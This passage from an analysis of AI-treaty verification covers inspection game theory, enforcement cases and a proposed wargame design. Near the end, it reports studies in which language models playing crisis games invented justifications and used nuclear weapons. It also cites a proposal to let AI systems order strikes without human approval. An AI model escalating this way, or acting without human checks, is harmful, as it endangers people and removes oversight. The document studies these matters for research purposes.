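The MIRI draft would stop the research, so there would be much less to leak. A published paper would also be a warning sign, whereas under Plan A it would be one of thousands. Scher notes that researchers who break a ban for ideological reasons might post their findings online, and nuclear inspectors already search the scientific literature for similar clues.

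The METR staff member strongly favours full openness but doubts governments will get it. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The more likely result is a limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

How long a treaty has to last affects the choice. If regulators halve the pace of algorithmic progress and two-thirds of the remaining progress leaks, as in the earlier calculation for Plan A, the leaks make up for a 30-fold shortage of compute in nine years. After 30 years, each hidden chip could achieve about 60,000 times as much as at the start. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and publishing the research for that long would make almost any limit on chips ineffective.

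## From suspicious evidence to a response

Chip records, sensors and informants produce evidence that a state may be cheating. Somebody then has to decide what the evidence means and how to respond, and a government considering cheating will try to predict those decisions. Good inspections will not deter it if it expects its rivals to argue over the findings for years.

### How likely discovery has to be

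Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *c* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *c*.

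Complying is better when this is below zero, which means that

*p* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. The same formula gives the 11 per cent in the first calculation, where a year of cheating gained 2 points overall if undetected and lost 16 if discovered.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
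|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

The fourth row applies to a government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance. Almost no inspection system would be good enough to deter such a government, even if its belief is wrong. In principle, a much larger penalty would restore deterrence, as in the last row. But a state that has won a decisive advantage may be too strong for anyone to punish, so the penalty would have to take effect before the covert programme succeeded.

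Relying on deterrence also leaves little protection if it fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of an AI pause in which a detection chance of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

### Three checks with a common weakness

Suppose that chip accounts, electricity meters and interviews each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a covert programme. If the three are independent, the programme has a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of escaping them all, so the chance of discovery is 78 per cent. That is more than enough if the threshold is 20 per cent. Verifiers would need seven such checks to reach 96 per cent.

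Independence is hard to achieve. If inspectors count chips, read meters and interview staff only at declared sites, a programme somewhere else escapes all three. Let *w* be the chance that a cheat has found a way to defeat every check at once. If each check still catches 40 per cent of all cheats, it must catch a share 0.4 ÷ (1 − *w*) of those who have found no such way. The combined chance of discovery is then

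(1 − *w*) × [1 − (1 − 0.4 ÷ (1 − *w*))³].

| Chance that one weakness defeats all three checks | Combined chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the last row, two of the three checks add nothing. An inspectorate that tested each method separately would not notice this, because it would measure 40 per cent for each method in every row.

Repeating a check has a similar limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how companies handle data, considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80 per cent of the faults in them. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three yearly audits. But if the auditor cannot recognise that kind of fault, the later audits don't help. A covert AI programme might also finish its work before the third year.

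### Why most alarms could be false

Inspectors will sometimes suspect an honest state. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of cheating and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest cases, and that the state had a 5 per cent chance of cheating before the test. In 1,000 such cases, 50 states cheat and the test catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest states. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are genuine, so an alarm means about a 30 per cent chance of cheating. Of the 865 states that pass, 10 are cheating, or about 1 per cent.

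These results depend heavily on what a government believed beforehand.

| Belief before the test that the other side is cheating | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 67% |

Two governments can see the same alarm, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether a breach is likely, because they began with different levels of trust. A government that trusted its partner will look for an innocent explanation, while one that was nearly certain of cheating will stay suspicious even if the inspectors find nothing.

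A further test helps if it is independent. If the probability of a secret programme starts at 5 per cent, one alarm raises it to 30 per cent, a second to 77 and a third to 96. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls from 30 to 9 per cent. It therefore makes sense to investigate before accusing anyone, unless both tests rely on the same faulty chip register, because the second alarm may then just repeat the first mistake.

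More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three 40 per cent checks has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors who act on any single alarm will wrongly suspect an honest state 27 per cent of the time. With the same 5 per cent starting probability of cheating, an alarm then means only a 13 per cent chance that the state is cheating. If inspectors wait until two of the three checks agree, false alarms fall below 3 per cent, but the chance of catching a cheat drops from 78 to 35 per cent. That is still enough to deter a state with a threshold of 20 per cent, but far too low to deter one that expects a decisive advantage.

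Avenhaus points out that when false alarms harm both sides, an inspectorate that is sure of the state's honesty has a reason to stop inspecting, which gives the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspectorate to commit credibly, in advance, to inspecting every time with a test of known sensitivity. An AI treaty could do this by setting a minimum level of inspection that later governments could not quietly reduce just because nothing had gone wrong.

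### A real breach with an innocent explanation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave nobody the right to check for breaches, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can deny a breach under such terms. In a study of past security agreements, Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed these weapons until defectors exposed the work.

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax can spread through meat, so the Soviet explanation was not absurd, and other governments had no agreed procedure for testing it. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

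A government hiding an AI programme could use a similar cover story, claiming that missing chips had broken or been resold, or that a new substation served a factory. The Soviet case is strong evidence that a government may run a forbidden programme for years after signing a treaty. It is weaker evidence on whether inspections would have exposed the programme, because there were none.

### From a first question to a refused visit

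Suppose American analysts cannot account for 29,000 Chinese H100s, enough for the run that the imaginary treaty forbids. They put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent.

Washington would normally begin by asking Beijing for an explanation in private. The START I treaty on nuclear arms created a commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts for this purpose. It met several times a year and kept its discussions confidential, and Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides settled their disputes through it and other diplomatic channels. Confidential talks let a government correct a mistake without embarrassment, but they also give a cheating government time to move the chips, so an AI treaty would need a deadline for answers.

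If the answer is unconvincing, Washington can demand a challenge inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors can start within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. An AI treaty would also have to settle how many inspections each side could demand. Kennedy's and Khrushchev's negotiators still disagreed on this in 1963. Daley notes that they had not agreed on inspection procedures or treaty language either, and that each inspection could be used to spy as well as to reassure.

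The difference between three visits and seven depended on how many tremors looked suspicious. The next table assumes that one suspicious tremor a year is a secret test and that inspectors choose at random which tremors to visit.

| Suspicious tremors a year | Chance of finding the test with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

Either number of visits would deter a state with a threshold of 20 per cent if there were 10 suspicious tremors, and neither would if there were 100. The dispute matters only in the middle row. Better seismology could have helped more than four extra visits, and better chip records could likewise help more than a larger quota of visits to data centres.

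If Beijing refuses the visit and says that the building holds military secrets, the refusal is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheats refuse more often than honest states do. If cheats refuse 90 per cent of the time and honest states 30 per cent, a 30 per cent probability of cheating rises to 56 per cent. If honest states refuse only 5 per cent of the time, it rises to 89 per cent. Equipment and procedures that protect secrets therefore also make any refusal more suspicious, because they leave an honest state with fewer reasons to refuse.

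Russia's refusals left the United States in a similar position. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022, and in January 2023 the State Department formally reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads. Washington had clear evidence that Russia was breaking the inspection rules, but could no longer properly check whether it was also breaking the limits. In June Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, a proportionate reply that did not restore inspections.

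### Iran after discovery

Iran's case went through almost every stage, from a secret programme to military force. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran began investing secretly in its nuclear programme in the late 1990s and that an opposition group exposed this in 2002. The group wanted to bring down the government, so other states had reason to treat its claims with caution. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then investigated and found that Iran had violated its obligations.

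The IAEA has no power to punish anyone. Its board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, 13 years after the exposure, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief.

The United States left the deal in 2018. American critics had argued, among other things, that Iran might still be able to cheat. Iran kept complying at first, according to the IAEA's reports, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

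A penalty deters cheating only if compliance offers protection from it. Suppose that an honest state suffers the full loss *c* with probability *a*. Avenhaus's condition for compliance then becomes

*p* > (*g* + *a* × *c*) ÷ (*g* + *c*).

If a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 40 when punished, the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent to deter cheating when honest states are never punished, and 60 per cent when they are punished half the time. If honest states are always punished, even certain detection gives them no reason to comply.

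In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, November 2026). Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and it has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026.

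The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replies that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has an interest in saying so, but a state under threat of attack does have a reason to hide where its remaining material is. Whoever is to blame, the strikes damaged the known plants, and inspectors afterwards lost track of the uranium. If a government bombed data centres to enforce an AI treaty, it might likewise lose track of the chips that survived.

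### How much time a discovery leaves

An AI treaty could not wait 13 years for a settlement. Gan estimates how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly resumed development during a pause. In Gan's example, the rival starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which has stopped development. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the rival starts cheating, the faster it catches up. If it started in the 24th month, it would need only 5.7 months.

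As this time shrinks, more of the discoveries come too late to matter, and the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes a voluntary pause impossible from the start, while halving it extends the pause to nearly 32 months, still short of the five years intended for Plan A's full pause.

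These dates depend on invented values for each country's gains and losses. Gan also takes several key numbers from the AI Futures Project, so the result is not independent evidence about Plan A. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, at least where the number of chips keeps growing. The effect strengthens the case for Davidson's alternative, which would stop that growth.

### Who would impose the penalty

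Detection deters cheating only if punishment is likely enough to follow. Suppose that the other parties punish a proven breach with probability *r*, and that otherwise the cheat keeps its gain. Then the probability of detection, *p*, multiplied by *r* must exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent and a one-in-four chance of punishment, inspectors would have to catch more than 80 per cent of cheats. If the chance of punishment is below one in five, even perfect inspections would not deter cheating.

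Germany's rearmament between the world wars is the classic example of states knowing about treaty violations but not enforcing the treaty. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles lacked the political will to do so, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recall in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

The Security Council would be of little use in enforcing an AI treaty, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The injured side would have to impose the penalty itself, and its most obvious option is to resume its own development. Gan assumes that a government would do this whenever recovering its position was worth the extra cost and danger. But if a government signed the treaty because it feared superintelligence, punishing its rival this way would bring superintelligence closer.

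Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors, it lost some of its rights under the chemical weapons treaty. An AI treaty might suspend a violator's access to shared technology. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This would prevent some arguments, although a government could still dispute whether the evidence met the agreed standard.

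### Political objections to Plan A

Plan A's ultimate penalty is to destroy the other side's data centres. A critic whose review the AI Futures Project replied to objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think the research is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other, and China eventually agrees to a mutual ban. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to expose their economies to destruction without knowing how they would resolve such disputes.

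One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and still considers this one an improvement on the present. That may be so, but without a procedure, alarms can only be referred to the two presidents.

The critic also contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar gives both sides a fairly clear signal that missiles are coming. Evidence of a forbidden AI project would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. Friedman adds that data centres built to be vulnerable might tempt a government to strike first, or to strike on a false alarm (seven out of ten alarms in the earlier example were false).

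Davidson, in his critique for Forethought, worries more that nobody would strike. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would protect the cheat. The injured side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild. By then, such factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy, and Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against mere export controls.

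As one remedy, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would make punishment more certain but also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm. If the systems waited for four independent alarms of the kind described earlier, the probability that a breach had occurred would be about 99.5 per cent, but they would detect only 41 per cent of breaches (0.8⁴). That is far below the threshold for a state that expects a decisive advantage and only an ordinary loss, though Plan A's penalty would be much larger than the 40 points in the table.

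Friedman's main objection is that there may be no deal both governments would accept, and so nothing to verify. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Without them, Beijing might see the deal as a way to keep China behind. Chinese leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker system that they controlled. The plan's critics add that China may not expect to lose the race. The plan's author answered that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China were stronger.

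Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate. The Chinese state can build quickly but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could demand concessions in return for their help with the chip supply, and Canada and Mongolia might not want to host data centres that other countries planned to bomb. All this would have to happen in about three years, but according to the plan's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

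Citizens could also object, because monitors would be able to read much of the world's AI traffic at a time when most business and politics might depend on AI. The critic calculates that the plan reserves only 100,000 H100e for private use with a full guarantee that nobody keeps users' data. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that other routes to advanced AI would bring worse surveillance.

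Plan A's authors individually put the chance of something like it happening at between 3 and 15 per cent, so they would accept many of these difficulties. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, with outsiders to settle disputes. Governments could begin this sooner, but it would constrain a covert programme much less. According to Plan A, there is also probably not enough time to build up slowly.

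### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any AI arms control with China. They argue that Beijing favours it for two reasons. First, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else. They see the same pattern in China's record on trade agreements and the Soviet Union's on arms control.

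The incentive they describe is real, and the Soviet biological programme supports their general point. But a trailing state could also want a treaty because it expects to lose the race and fears the result. Signing is consistent with both motives, so it is weak evidence of which one Beijing has. Their confidence in American compliance is also hard to reconcile with the Intelligence Rising games, in which American companies often deceived their own government.

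Dodge and Hochberg's broader argument depends on verification being almost impossible. They say it is, because the same AI model can do legal work in the morning and help with a cyber attack at noon. This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny chips to China through export controls, and they concede that smugglers and cloud services currently get around these. To close these gaps, American officials would need many of the same records of chip sales and locations that a treaty would use.

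### When restraint pays for both sides

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that auditors could independently verify limits on the most advanced AI.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a government will break an agreement if it values the improvement in its chance of winning more than avoiding the added risk of disaster, which could be a major war or the loss of control over AI.

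Suppose successful cheating is worth 1,000 points, a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, and being caught still means a loss of 40. If cheating adds a risk *q* of catastrophe, the gain from successful cheating falls to 1,000 − 10,000 × *q*.

| Added risk of catastrophe from cheating | Net gain | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 5% | 500 | 93% |
| 9% | 100 | 71% |
| 9.9% | 10 | 20% |
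| 10% | 0 | None |

A government that puts the danger at 10 per cent or more would comply without inspections, but one that puts it at 5 per cent is almost as hard to deter as one that sees no danger. Agreement between Washington and Beijing that AI is risky would therefore do little for a treaty unless both also thought the risk was large enough to outweigh the benefits of winning.

Each would also need to believe that the other thought so. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post imagined that both governments had learned of an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government refused to use the algorithm, knowing that the other could use it unseen. The commenter considered this possible but much more demanding than signing the deal. The same difficulty appears in Gan's model, where open racing remains a stable outcome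 even when a pause would be better for both countries.

### How good is good enough?

Many specialists in nuclear arms control would regard it as a mistake to demand that detection be certain. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) advise people designing AI verification not to plan around the worst case. They also say that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, although technology imposed limits too.

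The IAEA works to a more modest standard. Its inspectors aim to detect in good time when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, meaning an amount that could matter for a weapon. They do not have to account for every gram. Plan A's estimate of hidden compute uses an even looser standard. It covers whatever China could divert without leaving "unambiguous evidence of violation", in the words of *Additional research for Plan A*. Washington might have ambiguous evidence well before that point, and the plan's success could depend on its willingness to act on that evidence.

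For AI, negotiators would have to decide how many hidden chips are significant and how quickly inspectors must find them. The answer would depend on how much of an advantage cheating could bring, and governments disagree about that. It would also change every year, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model. A number of missing chips that inspectors could safely ignore at the start would eventually be enough for dozens of covert programmes.

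## How to build a game that tests a verification regime

The number of missing chips that inspectors can safely ignore depends partly on how well people use the evidence they have, and a game can test how well they use it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues' list of future work included exercises in which people try to evade a verification regime. None of the exercises described earlier had a player who chose which buildings to inspect.

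### What a game can measure

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) says that wargames can teach, explore a problem or answer a specific question by experiment. A game meant to teach or explore, such as Intelligence Rising, can produce a valuable idea in a single session. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in nuclear war. The game shocked its players and helped turn US policy away from the belief that governments could control nuclear escalation. A single verification game would also be useful if a player thought of a new way to hide chips, because engineers could then check whether it works.

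To find out whether more inspections reduce cheating, researchers need to run many games with more inspections and many with fewer, keeping everything else the same. These games could also show how often players misread evidence, how long they hesitate, and whether pressure leads them to accuse too soon.

Even a long series of games would not show how often real governments cheat. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, say the main strength of wargames is their ecological validity, meaning that players behave much as people do in real life. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts that games may be better than surveys in this respect, but thinks it is still a leap to assume that players would act like leaders whose decisions could destroy cities. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that games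 give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. Players may therefore cheat because complying is dull.

Players' boredom would raise the rate of cheating under both regimes, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence than either rate alone. The comparison is no longer useful if boredom leads nearly everyone to cheat under both.

A game also cannot measure an instrument's sensitivity, because the rules set that figure in advance. Engineers have to supply it from tests of real equipment.

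### A proposed design

The design below is a proposal based on the literature on experimental wargames, and nobody has played it. It borrows most from SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the game. The researchers wanted to assign players at random, change one thing at a time, record what players did, avoid pushing them towards a particular result, and let others repeat the experiment exactly.

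Three teams of two or three people play a host government, a rival government and an inspectorate. Both governments have signed a treaty that bans a certain AI model. The countries are fictional, because SIGNAL's early tests showed that even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played. The drawback is that players will not bring the real distrust between the United States and China into the game.

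The host has 20 buildings and a secret budget of 12 units. The forbidden model takes nine units, and the host can spend at most three on it in a round, so the work takes at least three rounds. The host can use the other three units to move the work between buildings, at one unit a move. It gains 15 points if it finishes the model and loses 10 if it is exposed, including its loss from the end of the treaty. The host therefore gains on average from cheating if the chance of exposure is below 15 ÷ 25, or 60 per cent.

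A computer generates the evidence from error rates that all the teams know:

- In each round, satellites raise an alarm at a building with forbidden work 40 per cent of the time, and at an innocent building 10 per cent of the time.
- A visit to a building with forbidden work finds it 80 per cent of the time.
- A visit to an innocent building turns up something suspicious 5 per cent of the time.

No umpire decides what the inspectors find. Tecott warns that umpires, who often work under time pressure and have their own aims for a game, sometimes push it in the direction they want.

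The weak and strong regimes differ only in the number of visits. The table shows the chance that inspectors find a programme that stays in one building for three rounds.

| Regime | Visits per round | Inspectors choose at random | Inspectors visit buildings with alarms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 12% | 37% |
| Strong | 4 | 41% | 74% |

Only the last figure is above the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating, so the strong regime works only if the host expects the inspectors to use the alarms well. A game can help to show whether inspectors do use them well and whether the host expects it. If the inspectors in the strong regime found 50 per cent of such programmes, they would be wasting much of their evidence.

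In a quarter of the games the host has no secret budget and cannot cheat, but only the host knows this. These games show how the rival treats an innocent state. Over eight rounds under the strong regime, inspectors make 32 visits to innocent buildings and have an 81 per cent chance of at least one suspicious finding. Under the weak regime they make eight visits and have a 34 per cent chance. The treaty earns both governments points in every round it lasts, so a false accusation also hurts the accuser.

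After each round from the third onwards, the organisers roll a die and stop the game on a six. Games then last eight rounds on average, and no team knows which round is the last. SIGNAL always lasted five rounds because its board version had to fit into scheduled events, and Letchford and colleagues accept that the fixed length probably influenced play. Organisers could avoid the scheduling problem by rolling the die beforehand and keeping the results secret. They could also use the same set of game lengths for both regimes, so that neither gets more long games by luck.

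The organisers randomly assign players to teams and regimes. The rules list forbidden work as one of several things the host can do, and the facilitator does not ask the host whether it wishes to cheat, unlike in Intelligence Rising's defection check. Everyone plays a practice round first. SIGNAL's designers found this worthwhile even when it left less time for collecting data, because fewer players then made poor opening moves that affected the rest of the game.

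*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way conflict between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and its ability to hold players' attention. The proposed game deliberately leaves out elections, a crisis over Taiwan and companies that deceive their own government. Including them would make it more realistic and probably more fun, but the more options players have, the more games researchers need to run before they can see a clear effect.

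### What to record

The computer would keep a record of five results:

- whether the host cheated, when it started and how much it spent
- whether the inspectors found the programme
- how many rounds passed between the first forbidden work, the first genuine finding and any accusation
- whether the rival accused an honest host
- whether the treaty was still in force at the end

The third item separates the delay in finding the programme from the delay in making an accusation afterwards. If inspectors find the programme in round three and the rival makes no accusation until round six, better instruments would not have shortened that three-round delay.

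In every round, the inspectors and the rival would also privately write down how likely they think the host is to be cheating. The computer can calculate the correct probability from the same evidence, starting from the share of hosts that cheat across the series. The gap between the players' estimates and the correct probability shows how badly they misread the evidence.

Some players will ignore the aims they are given. In SIGNAL, a few used nuclear weapons at random, and others tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie that the scoring made impossible. Researchers should decide before the first game whether to count such games, because otherwise they could exclude the ones that weaken their findings.

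They should also choose one main result in advance. If the regimes make no difference and the five results are independent, there is still a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will appear to differ between regimes at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### How many games it would take

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising did not report how many treaties players made or broke. Suppose five games had a treaty and somebody defected in all five. If the true rate of defection is *p*, the chance of this result is *p*⁵, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.55. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the rate is therefore about 55 per cent, so the true rate could be only slightly more than half.

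| Games with a treaty | Games with a defection | 95% lower bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |

Comparing two regimes takes many more games. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates of cheating under each regime, and *m* the average of the two. The number of games needed per regime is about

[1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

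The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the chance of seeing a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

| Cheating under the weak regime | Under the strong regime | Games needed per regime |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |

Only games in which the host can cheat count towards these totals. If a quarter of hosts cannot cheat, organisers need 52 games per regime to get 39 that count, or 104 games altogether. With eight new players in each game, that is 832 people. SIGNAL's board version took four hours including instruction, and 104 games of that length would take 416 hours, about twice as long as the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The online version took an hour. SIGNAL's designers collected data from 447 online games but only 32 board games,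 so a series of 104 looks feasible online but much harder in person.

Reusing the same groups saves less than it seems to, because a group that cheats once will probably cheat again. If each group plays *k* games and the correlation between the results of its games is *ρ*, the number of games needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*. With four games per group and a correlation of 0.3, the number needed rises from 39 to 75.

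Measuring the rate of false accusations requires more games with honest hosts than the 104-game plan provides, which is only 13 per regime. Even if the rival accused none of those 13 hosts, the true rate could be as high as 21 per cent. To distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 20 per cent, researchers would again need 39 games per regime, all with honest hosts.

### Language models as players

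League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while people complete dozens over months. At that rate, all 104 games might take less than a day. How well the results apply to governments would depend on how closely the models play like people.

The first detailed comparison of human and model players is now mainly of historical interest. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play a crisis between the United States and China, and simulated the same game with three OpenAI models. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched the experts best, choosing 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as they did. GPT-4o matched them on nine. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with each other too easily, and describing them as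 pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

More recent models have also had difficulty matching human players. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Three of the simulations had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The second round matters more for a treaty game, because players have to react to what has already happened. The models also explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning, which makes them poorly suited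 to playing a cheating party.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes another test, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. It put real pressure on them. At one point it invented a legal justification for Russia's presence in a disputed area, and the allies argued over how to respond. But experts on Russia found it too rational and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. An AI playing the host with similar restraint might never try the reckless kind of cheating that an inspectorate also has to catch.

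Studies of simpler games suggest that models reproduce group behaviour better than individual behaviour. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that cooperation in a model's games fell early and then levelled off, as it had in an experiment with people, but the model did not respond to its neighbours' behaviour as the people had. In a supply-chain game, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found much less variation among models than among people, and treated this as an advantage because it makes effects easier to see. The lack of variation is a drawback when testing verification, because one unusual player can make a treaty fail. Newer models may not solve the problem, since according to research reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models become more predictable as they become more capable.

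*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) offers the explanation that models calculate the rational choice and leave out the ways people depart from it. If so, models would be adequate substitutes for people only where people are nearly rational. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how strange people are.

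Models are not always restrained, however. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crises against each other and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie suspect the models learned this from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats far more than backing down. League and Dawson's models avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, but used nuclear weapons when one side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say which explanation is right. In a treaty game, telling the host to "win the AI race" instead of "protect your country" might therefore change the rate of cheating more than the inspections do.

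### Models that play their own makers

The AI-run game closest to the subject of this treaty is *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), which simulates competition between AI companies. Claude played Anthropic, GPT played OpenAI, Gemini played Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model played DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two of seven actions, such as buying compute or lobbying its government, and can message the others. The builders ran dozens of three-year games and call their findings preliminary.

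The scoring strongly affected how the models played. Part of the score came from resources and part from a panel of three models that judged how well each company had behaved. The players bought more compute when resources counted for more, and sent more honest messages and showed more restraint when the panel's verdict did. DeepSeek's model repeatedly became more transparent and democratic than its assigned values implied, and the builders are not certain why. Its behaviour is weak evidence of what DeepSeek's managers would do.

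The simulation does not yet test a treaty. None of its seven actions creates an agreement, and rules for verifiable compliance are still only planned. A panel of models reads each player's reasoning before its move takes effect and can send the move back. A company planning a covert programme would reveal it to the panel, so the builders would have to change the review step too.

### Why a thousand runs may count as five

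Runs of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation formula for groups of players applies here too. If the correlation between runs is *ρ*, then *n* runs of one model reveal as much about models in general as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

runs of different, unrelated models. With a correlation of 0.2, ten runs count as 3.6, a hundred as 4.8 and a thousand as 5.0. More runs never bring the total above five. League and Dawson compare the problem to weighing a steak again and again while the butcher's thumb is on the scale.

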